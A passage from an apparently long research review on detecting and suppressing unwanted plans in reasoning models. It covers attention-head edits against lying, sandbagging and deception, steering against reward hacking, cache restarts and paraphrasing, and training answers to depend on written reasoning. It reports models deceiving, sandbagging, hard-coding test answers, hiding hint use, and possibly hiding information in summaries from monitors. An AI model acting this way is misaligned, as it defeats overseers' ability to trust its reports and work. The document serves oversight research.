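Later work supports the basic result. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector taken from a model before reasoning training could trigger backtracking in the model after that training. The vector did more than make words like "wait" more likely. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that choosing sentences by their surface wording weakens the vectors, because some sentences only look like examples of a behaviour. Filtering out those sentences improved results on MATH-500.

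*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how suppressing backtracking affects accuracy. When the researchers suppressed it just after a model had proposed an answer, the model recovered from wrong answers slightly less often, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Only 11% to 16% of traces contained more than one distinct proposed answer, so the edit had few chances to change the result. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost the same even when an edit makes a model worse on the cases where the behaviour matters.

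### Why a plan is harder to remove than a style

A style edit only has to move the output in roughly the right direction. If the goal is more backtracking, for example, it doesn't matter where the backtracking occurs, and an average over many examples is enough to produce it. Removing a plan takes more precision, because the edit must change one intention and leave the rest of the model's work intact. If a developer pushes the coding agent away from everything related to deletion, it may also stop removing obsolete code when the user asks it to.

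Likewise, in the rhyme experiments, steering from one sound to another worked much better than steering from one particular word to another. An unwanted plan may also exist in several places. Or other heads may compensate for those an edit disables, as may have happened when researchers removed receiver heads.

None of the cache edits described above targeted deception or reward hacking, and apparently no published experiment has reduced either by directly editing cached keys or values. Researchers have tried to reduce such behavior by editing attention heads and the residual stream.

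### Heads involved in lying and underperformance

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie in response to simple factual questions that it could normally answer. They searched for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate at which it makes honest mistakes. They also disrupted lying by stopping the tokens just before the answer from attending to words such as "lie" in the prompt.

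That second result suggests that the edit may have removed an instruction rather than an intention of the model's own, because a model that can't read the instruction to lie will answer as usual. Huan and colleagues report that their interventions maintained performance on standard benchmarks, which makes general damage to the model less likely.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They measured which attention heads' outputs varied together across 400 questions, then chose the heads that lost most of these connections when the prompt told the model to underperform. In all four models, zeroing these heads at the last prompt token recovered more accuracy than zeroing random heads did on average. When the models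 were trying to answer correctly, the same edit lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

The size of the recovery varied a lot. With five solved examples in the prompt, the edit raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on MMLU from 20% to 47%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 73% to 76.5%. It added only 0.5 and 1.4 points in two models trained to hide their ability unless they saw a password. Those two models are closer to the case that worries developers, because their unwanted tendency comes from training rather than from a prompt.

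Partial edits may be less reliable than complete ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested ways to reduce a model's compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Scaling the outputs of important heads up or down, or biasing their attention, had weak and inconsistent effects. Removing the heads worked much better and mostly preserved the model's behaviour on harmless requests. But *The Horcrux* (2025) found that reweighting attention reduced a small planning model's reliance on misaligned features.

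### Interrupting a decision to deceive

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) is the closest test involving attention heads and an unwanted plan. Merrill and Srivastava put four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, without telling the models to deceive. In one, the model sells a used car with defects that only it knows about, and in another it bluffs in a card game.

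To find where a model decides to deceive, the researchers cut a trace after a sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. They call a sentence a commitment point if it raises this rate by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first commitment point came 57% to 67% of the way through the trace, depending on the model. But only 16% to 58% of deceptive traces had one, so many had no obvious single sentence at which to edit.

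At each commitment point, the researchers compared the deceptive sentence with an honest alternative that the model had written from the same starting text. They used the card game to select between 0.8% and 8.3% of the attention heads, then replaced those heads' outputs during the deceptive sentence with their outputs from the honest one. In the other four situations, this lowered the deceptive sentence's probability by 31% to 77%. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads typically lowered it by less than 15%.

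Heads chosen in a card game also mattered in a car sale, which is encouraging. But the measure is the probability of one sentence, and the model could still deceive in different words. The method also needs an honest continuation to copy from.

A second experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers computed the average difference between honest and deceptive outputs, added it to the selected heads of a 7-billion-parameter model for the first 50 tokens after the cut, and then let the model finish. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, across ten starting points in each situation. They point out that the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped, so longer steering might reduce deception further.

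The main experiments don't measure what else the edit changed. The labels are also imperfect, because in a maze task any advice that leads off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model just made a mistake.

Such an edit also has to start at the right moment. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise commitment points from changes in where heads attend. Outside the training data, the classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, so they do better than chance but would miss many commitments or raise many false alarms.

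### Reducing reward hacking in a coding agent

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested a case very similar to the coding agent that deletes a failing test. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Runs lasted up to 120 turns.

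From earlier runs, they computed a direction in the residual stream that separates sentences in which the model decides to cheat from those in which it declines to. One of their edits, called capping, acts only when a state h goes too far along this direction v:

h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

If the threshold τ is 2, the edit reduces a state's component along v from 5 to 2 but leaves a component of 1 unchanged. The researchers also tried adding a fixed vector to every reasoning token, and used optimisation to find vectors that made honest statements more likely.

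| Edit | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the uncorrupted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written instructions not to cheat | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping along the cheating direction (τ = −8) | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Capping along an optimised vector (τ = −8) | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Adding an optimised vector (strength 16) | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance, but the drop in cheating is too large to be explained that way. This drop is the best evidence so far that an internal edit can reduce this kind of behaviour while leaving ordinary performance roughly intact.

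Capping along the cheating direction also raised the share of runs that neither cheated nor submitted an honest attempt, from 13% without an edit to 25%, so honest work did not replace all of the cheating. Meek and colleagues also found that steering away from cheating partly pushes the model towards finishing the task, so some of the effect may come from making it submit sooner.

Plain instructions worked about as well as most of the edits. The researchers argue that instructions are easier to undo, and they showed that the instructions lost most of their benefit when another sentence told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. The researchers don't report how the steered model responds to that sentence, so it isn't clear that steering is more robust.

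The edits also worked on everyday writing tasks, but less well. The original direction cut cheating from 42% to 28%. A vector adapted to the new tasks cut it to 6% but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%.

These edits change the residual stream at one layer for every reasoning token, which also changes the keys and values that higher layers store for those tokens. However, they don't show which stored entries or heads the decision depends on. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) steers agents against a similar direction and treats this as a way to probe the model, "not as a complete mitigation".

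### What would a convincing test measure?

A successful edit would have to do three things: reduce the unwanted behaviour, preserve ordinary performance, and stop the plan from coming back later in the trace. Existing experiments cover these unevenly:

| Work | Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary performance | Does the plan return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Lying when told to | Reported as maintained on standard benchmarks | The edit stays in place |
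| Niyigaba and colleagues | Sandbagging, from a prompt or training | Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points | The edit comes just before a short answer |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Deception encouraged by incentives | Not in the main experiments | The edit ends after 50 tokens, and half of continuations still deceive |
| Meek and colleagues | Cheating on corrupted tests | Similar solve rate for most edits | The edit stays in place |

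For the coding agent, a researcher would start from runs in which the agent is likely to delete the test, apply the edit at the suspected states, and sample many continuations. The researcher should count every way of cheating, because an agent that stops deleting the test might rewrite it or hard-code the expected answer instead. The researcher should then apply the same edit to runs with no unwanted plan, including some in which the user has asked the agent to delete a test. Edits of equal size to random heads or cache entries would show whether the location mattered, and trying a written instruction instead would show whether a simpler method works as well.

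To find out whether the plan returns, the researcher has to remove the edit and let the agent run for as long as it would in real use. If the agent could adopt the plan again at 20 later points, with an independent 5% chance at each, the plan would return in 64% of runs. A test that stopped after the first point would detect it in only 5%.

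## Can an unwritten plan be blocked by rebuilding or restricting the cache?

A developer has to know roughly where a plan is in the cache to edit it out. One who doesn't might instead discard the coding agent's whole cache and have the software recompute it from the text. This alone doesn't remove the plan, because the same model reading the same tokens produces the same cache, including any plan it held. The agent might sample a different next word afterwards, but it might have done that without the rebuild.

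Rebuilding the cache removes anything the current text doesn't account for, such as a steering vector someone added to the cache or leftovers from a block the software has since deleted. But if the agent formed its plan from text that is still there, the developer also has to change which text the agent keeps, how that text is worded, or the model that computes the states.

Suppose the agent has read a failing test that expects 12 where the program returns 10. It has written "let me open the test file", and its internal states at those words already encode the plan to delete the test.

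| What the developer changes | What the agent continues from |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same words, with the same states |
| The text kept | A short note, "the test expects 12 and the program returns 10", without the rest of the trace |
| The wording | "I'll look at the file that contains the tests" |
| The model that computes the states | The same words, with states from an earlier version of the model |

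### Restarting from a short text

Several groups have built systems that restart a model regularly, though their aim was to save computation. In ordinary reasoning, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the cost of attention grows with the square of the trace's length. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, avoid this by having the model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk:

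1. The software clears the cache.
2. It builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace and roughly the last 4,000 tokens of the chunk. The researchers keep the first 100 because they may contain a plan for solving the problem.
3. The model processes this prompt from scratch, which gives the carried-over tokens new keys and values, and then reasons for another 4,000 tokens.

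The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model this way, with a total budget of 24,000 tokens. It did better on three mathematics competitions than a version trained with the same budget and full access to its own trace. They estimate that training with restarts takes about a quarter of the usual GPU time for very long traces.

Even without such training, the larger models GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B came close to their normal accuracy with 16,000-token chunks. In one comparison on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 with restarts and 159 without, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way. The clearest loss was on crosswords, where a model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. Both models did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 ones.

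Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, carry less text forward. The model writes a summary at the end of each round, and the next round starts from the question and that summary alone. The researchers fine-tuned the same small DeepSeek model on traces that they had divided into rounds of up to 6,000 tokens, with summaries of up to 1,000. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers. The table compares the result with ordinary reasoning after the same kind of reinforcement learning:

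| Test | Ordinary reasoning | Restarts from summaries |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 38.8% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.8% | 37.5% |

The model with restarts wrote about 40% more tokens, which may account for some of its advantage, though it still finished sooner. With the larger Qwen3-4B, the average advantage was only 1.6 points.

Restarts need not reduce accuracy once a model has been trained with them, which makes it more likely that unfamiliar states caused much of MEMENTO's 15-point loss.

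### What a restart would and wouldn't guarantee

After a restart, information can reach the next chunk only through text, which a monitor can read in full. If the agent continues from the note about 12 and 10, the states at "let me open the test file" are gone. Any long unwritten computation also has to start again at the bottom layer, using only the kept text.

But the agent can form the same plan again after a restart, because the failing test and the tendencies that led to the plan are still there. How much restarts help depends on how likely that is. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of settling on deletion in each chunk, keeps the plan once it has formed, and acts in the fifth chunk. Without restarts, it has the plan by then in 67% of runs. With restarts between chunks, it has the plan only if it forms it in the fifth chunk, which happens in 20% of runs. Restarts don't help if the failing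 test leads the agent to the same plan every time.

A chunk of 8,000 tokens also gives the agent plenty of room to form a plan and carry it out before the next restart. Shorter chunks would leave less room, but the model that Aghajohari and colleagues trained with 2,000-token chunks was less accurate throughout training than their models trained with 4,000-token or 8,000-token chunks.

An overseer may also want to choose when a restart happens, for example just after a monitor raises an alarm. In *InftyThink+*, the model's own output determines when it stops and summarises. When Yan and colleagues interrupted the trained model at fixed or random points instead, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell by 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points. That loss seems tolerable for an occasional forced restart.

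It is harder to be sure that the carried-over text means only what it appears to mean. At up to 17 bits per token, 4,000 tokens can hold 68,000 bits, far more than a coded reminder to delete a test would need. In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, Yan and colleagues replaced the model's summaries with ones that another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote from the same reasoning. The replacements raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards, with similar drops on the other two sets.

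Yan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model to write summaries that suit its own later reasoning. The model may have learned to choose more useful facts, which is the more obvious explanation, or it may have begun to store information in its choice of words, which a different summariser wouldn't preserve. Both explanations fit the results, including the finding that the original DeepSeek model, which hadn't had this training, made poorer use of the trained model's summaries.

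Having people read the summaries only partly addresses this. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026), which also trains a model to summarise its reasoning step by step, reports that two annotators checked 20 summaries and found one that missed critical information. With so few summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. The annotators were looking for missing content, whereas an overseer worried about a hidden plan needs to know whether the summary contains something extra.

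### Rewording the trace

Paraphrasing targets information that depends on exact wording. A second model rewrites a reasoning step, and the software recomputes the cached states from that point on before the first model continues. If the agent had been using "let me open" to mean "delete" and "let me look at" to mean "repair", the rewrite would disrupt those hidden meanings.

The agent's plan probably doesn't depend on a code, though. The paraphrase "I'll look at the file that contains the tests" means the same as the original sentence, and the agent reads it in the same situation, so its new states are likely to hold the same plan. Paraphrasing should work much better against hidden messages than against intentions that follow from the text's plain meaning.

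The summary replacement in *InftyThink+* gives a rough idea of how much rewording reduces accuracy. Another model rewrote everything the first one carried forward, which is a drastic kind of rewording, and the trained model's accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Rewording single steps might reduce accuracy less, but it would happen more often, and each rewrite takes extra time.

Schulz suggests using the loss of accuracy from paraphrasing as a test. A developer trains a model without a paraphraser, then adds one when the model is in use. If accuracy doesn't drop, the exact wording probably wasn't carrying anything the model needed for those tasks. A drop is harder to interpret, because the paraphraser may have lost a detail. Schulz prefers to leave the paraphraser out of training because a model trained with one could learn codes that survive paraphrasing. In an experiment by Mathew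 and colleagues that Schulz cites, two models trained against a paraphraser still passed each other hidden messages.

### Taking the states from a trusted model

Schulz also proposes, but doesn't test, keeping the words and changing which model computes the states. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning would read the text and supply all the cached keys and values, while the trained model would choose each new token. If the agent learned to delete tests during reinforcement learning, the frozen copy's states at "let me open the test file" shouldn't contain the plan to delete them. The trained model could still form the plan within a single forward pass, or pass it on through the words it chooses.

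### Removing only part of the cache

A restart discards nearly all of the cache. Many systems already discard cached tokens more selectively to save memory, and a developer might hope that this would also disrupt an unwritten plan. Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested how eleven methods of shrinking the cache affect a model's reasoning in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* Ten of the methods evict tokens, meaning they delete some tokens' keys and values and keep the rest. The other, KIVI, keeps every token but stores its keys and values at only two bits of precision.

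In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B first wrote a complete trace with nothing removed from the cache. The researchers then ran the same trace through the model again, compressed the trace's part of the cache, and had the model write its solution. Because every method started from the same words, any difference between methods came from what remained in the cache. The eviction methods kept 256 tokens, about 2% of a typical trace on the AIME problems.

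Ai and colleagues used three measures. The first is ordinary accuracy. For the second, a language model judged whether the written solution supported its answer, and the researchers counted how many of the correct answers had faulty reasoning. A human auditor agreed with the judge on about 95% of 400 outputs. For the third, they inserted a false statement of the answer at the start, middle or end of the trace, and counted how often the model's final answer stayed the same. These are the results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

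| What the model can read | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with faulty reasoning | Answers unchanged by a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full cache | 67.4% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| Every token at two-bit precision (KIVI) | 67.4% | 4.5% | 90.7% |
| 256 tokens chosen by attention (SnapKV) | 50.0% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| The first few tokens and the most recent ones (StreamingLLM) | 20.0% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
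| No trace | 18.9% | 4.8% | – |

With SnapKV, the model still got half the problems right, but about two-thirds of those correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Among problems where the model gave the same correct answer with and without compression and had reasoned soundly with the full cache, SnapKV made the reasoning faulty in 65% of cases and KIVI in 4%. In nearly all of SnapKV's faulty solutions, the model seemed to start from the answer and build a justification around it.

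The effect of evicting cache entries depends on the task. On GPQA-Diamond, one eviction method matched the full cache's accuracy of about 58%, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose from 42% to 90%. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model can get many right without a proper argument. This was harder in a test that required finding exact facts in a long document, and accuracy there fell from 79% to between 28% and 61%.

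The third measure needs careful interpretation. On AIME with SnapKV, the model gave a different answer in 38% of trials with a false statement but adopted the false answer in only 2%, so most of the changes look like general instability. On GPQA-Diamond, the model adopted the false answer in 8% to 22% of trials with eviction, compared with 1.6% with the full cache, perhaps because the eviction methods had removed the steps that would have contradicted it.

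The gap between answers and reasoning was also much smaller when the model wrote its own trace with a compressed cache, as it would in normal use. On AIME 2026, with 2,048 tokens kept, three attention-based methods cut accuracy from 57% to between 23% and 27%, and only one of the 23 correct answers had faulty reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the same methods cut accuracy by about 12 points and raised the share of faulty reasoning from 24% to between 25% and 31%.

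None of this involved an unwanted plan, but it suggests that eviction would be a poor way to remove one. In the replay experiment, conclusions often survived when the reasoning behind them didn't. A decision to delete a test is also a short conclusion, and methods that keep the most-attended tokens may well keep it. They could also discard the tokens that would have shown an investigator why the agent made it. Lowering the precision of the whole cache wouldn't help either, since KIVI left the model's behaviour on AIME almost unchanged.

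### Filtering a cache before another agent reads it

When AI agents work together, they usually exchange text. The receiving agent computes its own internal states from that text, so it gets only what the sender wrote. Some newer systems save time by sending the KV cache instead of text. The receiver can then use information that the sender never wrote down, and a monitor that reads messages has no text to check.

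Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, put a learned filter on this channel. Before an agent sends its keys and values, the filter transforms them. To train it, the researchers pit it against a decoder that tries to reconstruct the sender's private input, such as a user's personal details, from the transformed cache. The two take turns:

- The decoder learns to lower its reconstruction loss, L_rec, which is small when it recovers the private input well.
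- The filter learns to lower L_task − β × L_rec, where L_task is small when the agents complete their task. It therefore tries to keep the cache useful while raising the decoder's loss, and β sets how much weight privacy gets.

The researchers tested the filter on three sets of tasks that measure privacy leaks, with models from the Qwen3, Gemma and Llama families. The table shows one setting, in which four Qwen3-4B agents pass information down a line. An attack succeeds when the decoder recovers the private input.

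| Protection | Attack success | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.78 |
| Training agents to respect privacy in what they output | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.61 |
| Adding random noise | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.71 |

In the four main settings with this model, LCGuard lowered task accuracy by 1 to 4 points and helpfulness by 0.06 to 0.07. The agents in the second row had learned to keep private information out of their outputs, but an attacker could recover it from their caches almost as often as before.

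In a separate test, Asif and colleagues also varied the attacker. Attack success rose from 28.5% with the weakest decoder to 36.5% with the strongest, so a low success rate with one decoder doesn't mean the information is gone.

The filter has another limitation with plans. During training, the researchers know each private input and can check whether the decoder has recovered it. A plan that forms inside the sending agent isn't one of its inputs, so a developer would need labelled examples of the plan to train a similar filter against it. Even then, a plan of an unfamiliar kind could pass through.

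## Can training force the answer to depend on the written reasoning?

Rebuilding or filtering the cache takes extra work every time a model runs. A developer could instead train the model so that the information that determines its answer passes through the written trace, where an ordinary text monitor can read it.

Training can also teach a model to leave the cause of its answer out of its written reasoning. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar taught the small model Gemma-3-1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without. Its written reasoning was plausible but never referred to a hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) looked for changes to reinforcement learning that would make the written reasoning include the cause of the answer.

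### Two routes from prompt to answer

Jia and colleagues divide a run into a prompt P, a reasoning trace C and an answer A. The prompt can affect the answer through the trace (P → C → A). It can also affect the answer directly (P → A), because attention heads at the answer tokens can attend to the prompt. Jia and colleagues want to discourage this shortcut, because it can determine the answer even when the trace looks sensible.

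They require three things of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low. H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p over the possible answers, which is zero when one answer is certain.
- Completeness: given the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

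To estimate sufficiency, they have a separate reference model read the trace and compute the entropy of its predicted answer. For the other two properties, they mask either the prompt or the trace from the answer tokens and measure how far the prediction moves:

KL-DE = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

DE stands for direct effect. A faithful trace should have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec.

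They also measure both properties without masking anything. For each token t, they compute gₜ, which is how strongly a tiny change to that token's input vector would affect the probability of the answer. They then add up these gradients for the prompt and for the trace, and divide each sum by the total for all tokens:

Grad-DE = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens

Grad-Nec = Σ gₜ over the trace / Σ gₜ over all tokens

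If the gradients add up to 6 for the prompt, 3 for the reasoning trace and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.6 and Grad-Nec is 0.3, so the answer is more sensitive to the prompt than to the trace.

### One hinted question

Suppose the prompt reads "What is 17 × 24? A Stanford professor guessed 418." The model's written reasoning correctly reaches 408, but its final answer is 418.

A reader would expect 408 from the trace alone. If the reference model gives 408 a probability of 0.95 and 418 a probability of 0.05, the entropy is about 0.2, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The trace passes the sufficiency test because entropy measures only how certain the prediction is, not whether it matches the model's answer. But the trace fails the completeness test. If the model makes the same prediction as the reference model from the trace alone, but gives 418 a probability of 0.9 when it can also read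 the prompt, KL-DE is about 2.4.

Suppose the trace contains a false sum, 340 + 68 = 418, and never mentions the professor. The trace determines the answer and the prompt adds nothing to it, so the trace is both sufficient and complete by the formulas. Jia and colleagues describe silent hint-following as a failure of completeness, but their formula doesn't detect it when the trace contains a made-up calculation that reaches the hinted answer. A test of necessity might, for example if a researcher changed the total in the trace to 428. If the model still answered 418, the written sum probably hadn't produced the answer.

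### Do the measures agree with outside judges?

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-14B science questions from GPQA with added hints, and kept the cases where a hint changed the answer. Four leading language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, without using the judges' labels. KL-Nec wrongly rated R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

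Hinted questions may cause a trace to score badly on necessity even when it fully discloses the hint. If a trace reads "the professor says 418, so I'll go with that", masking it may not change the answer, because the model can still read 418 in the prompt.

KL-DE has a different problem when the model is almost certain of its answer, as it often is after reinforcement learning. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.999 with everything visible. If masking the prompt lowers this to 0.001, KL-DE is about 6.9, and if masking lowers it to 0.000001, KL-DE is about 13.8. The second score is twice the first, even though the masked model would almost never give that answer in either case. On a model trained to repair code, the researchers found that KL-DE varied strongly with the model's certainty, but not consistently in one direction. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly, so they rely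 mainly on the gradient measures.

This validation is weak because it compares only two models. A measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly, and the models also differ in size and training.

The judges' criterion is also open to dispute. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three small models and found that when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of traces didn't mention it. But replacing such a trace with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint. When they sampled 16 traces per question from Gemma-3-4B, at least one mentioned a professor's hint in nearly 90% of cases. They therefore consider many of the traces that omit a hint incomplete rather than unfaithful.

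That helps a monitor little, because it usually has only one trace to read. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of traces would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. Extra attempts also hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

### Four changes to training

Jia and colleagues start from a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a checker scores them. The software then runs the finished responses through the model again and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The researchers change only this second pass, so the model writes its responses and earns rewards as usual. They tried four changes:

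- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the second pass. The model then has to predict the answer from the trace.
- The gradient mask leaves attention alone but blocks the learning signal that would flow back through it. The answer can still draw on the prompt, but the update doesn't directly reinforce this.
- CoT gradient lets only the computation at trace tokens change the weights.
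- FACT, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, shifts the prompt's internal vectors slightly in the direction that most disrupts the response, then trains the model to produce the response anyway.

For CoT gradient, let m be 1 at trace tokens and 0 elsewhere. A layer with input X, weights W and bias b computes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and sg tells the software to treat W as a constant. The output is the same as usual, but only the first term can change the weights. The layer uses the same weights at every position, however, so anything it learns at trace tokens also affects the prompt and the answer.

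FACT computes its disturbance as δ = ε × sign(∇L), where L is the training loss and ε sets the size of the shift.

A model trained in any of these ways runs with normal attention afterwards, so its answer tokens can still attend directly to the question. The developer relies on the model having learned to use this direct route less. The method in *CASE* also masks the question from the answer tokens at run time, which blocks the direct route for every answer, whatever the model has learned.

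Masking only during training can also leave the model unprepared for normal use. *HybridThinker* (2026) describes this problem in a method for compressing reasoning steps. When training always blocked the direct path, the model was not trained to use a path that would be open at run time. Leaving it open throughout training made the model rely on it too heavily, so *HybridThinker* blocks it at random for only some steps. The update mask could cause a similar mismatch. The gradient mask and CoT gradient avoid it because they leave the model's predictions unchanged during the second pass.

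The two masks also don't work with the fast attention software that developers normally use, and the memory they require grows with the square of the text's length.

### Hints and gameable tests

In the first experiment, Gemma-3-1B solved multiplication and division problems that came with a hint, a guess from "a Stanford professor". The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model that always copied it would score about 75%. Accuracy levelled off near that figure with ordinary training and most of the modified versions. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom wrote the hinted number in its trace. All four changes made it write the number there much more often. CoT gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy on problems with wrong hints.

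The number's appearance is weak evidence of openness. Since most hints were right, a model that ignored the professor and solved the problem would usually write the same number. The researchers therefore also changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or in the trace, and compared how far each change moved the predicted answer:

(KL from changing the trace − KL from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two)

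A score of 1 means only the trace matters, and −1 means only the prompt does. Ordinary training pushed the score further below zero over time. CoT gradient and the two masks kept the score near or above zero, and FACT helped less consistently. These scores are better evidence that the changes worked, but a score near zero means the prompt and the trace matter about equally, so the shortcut had weakened without disappearing.

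The second experiment is closer to the coding agent that deletes a failing test. Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters received buggy programs with visible tests, and earned a reward for passing them. Every version of the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, and more and more of its solutions were lookup tables containing the expected outputs. The trace almost never showed the lookup table with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but showed it much more often with CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT. A language model that judged the traces of cheating solutions found that nearly all those from CoT gradient training disclosed the cheating. The larger model showed the same pattern.

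The gradient mask may have failed because the model could still use the prompt to predict the answer during the second pass, so training could improve the prediction without making the trace more informative. The update mask stops the model from using the prompt this way, so any improvement has to come through the trace.

In one published example, the traces from the three successful methods contained criticism of the original program, followed by a lookup table described as a correction, although the prompt had told the model not to hard-code the tests. The traces therefore showed the cheat, but a monitor could have found the same table in the submitted code without reading them. A trace would be more useful if an agent wrote out its plan before deleting a test.

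The third experiment tested whether the effect carried over to hints the model had never seen in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They used only CoT gradient, because the two masks needed too much memory. On problems without hints, CoT gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Both models followed wrong hints about equally often, but ordinary training made the model less likely to reveal that it had followed one. With CoT gradient, about 90% of hint-following responses revealed the hint at least implicitly, and explicit acknowledgements held steady.

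If "implicitly" means that the trace contains the hinted number, as it does in the arithmetic experiment, the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that follows a wrong hint gives that number as its answer, so any trace that ends by stating the answer would count. The steady rate of explicit acknowledgements is stronger evidence.

### A shortcut through the reasoning tokens

The prompt can also affect the answer by a third route, through the trace's cached states rather than its words. Suppose the prompt contains the professor's guess, 418, and the model writes "let me work this out carefully". As the model processes those words, attention heads copy 418 from the prompt into their keys and values. The answer tokens then get the number from these cached states without attending to the prompt, even though 418 doesn't appear in the written trace.

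The experiments on deleted blocks and rows of dots make this plausible. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) adds evidence from ordinary reasoning. The researchers copied the internal state of one reasoning token into a run where the same model answered the same math question directly. The copied state could lead the model to the right answer even when the written reasoning it came from was wrong.

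The update mask and gradient mask act only on attention from the answer to the prompt, so training can still strengthen a copy that passes through the trace's states. CoT gradient concentrates learning on the trace tokens, including any information they store for the answer to use. FACT disturbs the prompt before the trace tokens attend to it, so it should weaken both unwritten routes, but it applies only a small shift, and its results on arithmetic were mixed.

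The measures have similar gaps. KL-DE misses the cached route because masking the prompt from the answer leaves the trace's states intact. Grad-DE includes this route because a prompt token's gradient covers every internal path to the answer, but it can't separate the cached route from the direct one. The reference model receives only the trace's text, so its entropy is the best sign that the answer is in the text. CoT gradient lowered this entropy in all three experiments, which is encouraging, but a model can write its answer in the trace and still reach it by another route.

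The run-time mask in *CASE* also allows influence through the trace's cached states. *CASE* counts this influence as passing through the reasoning, but a monitor that reads only text would still miss it.

The same work tests how much training achieves without a run-time mask. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary examples and three altered kinds: traces that argue for a different answer, questions with a misleading suggestion, and traces without their question. They then tested it on 500 school science questions:

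| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed when dots replaced the trace | Answers changed when a different question replaced the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Run-time mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

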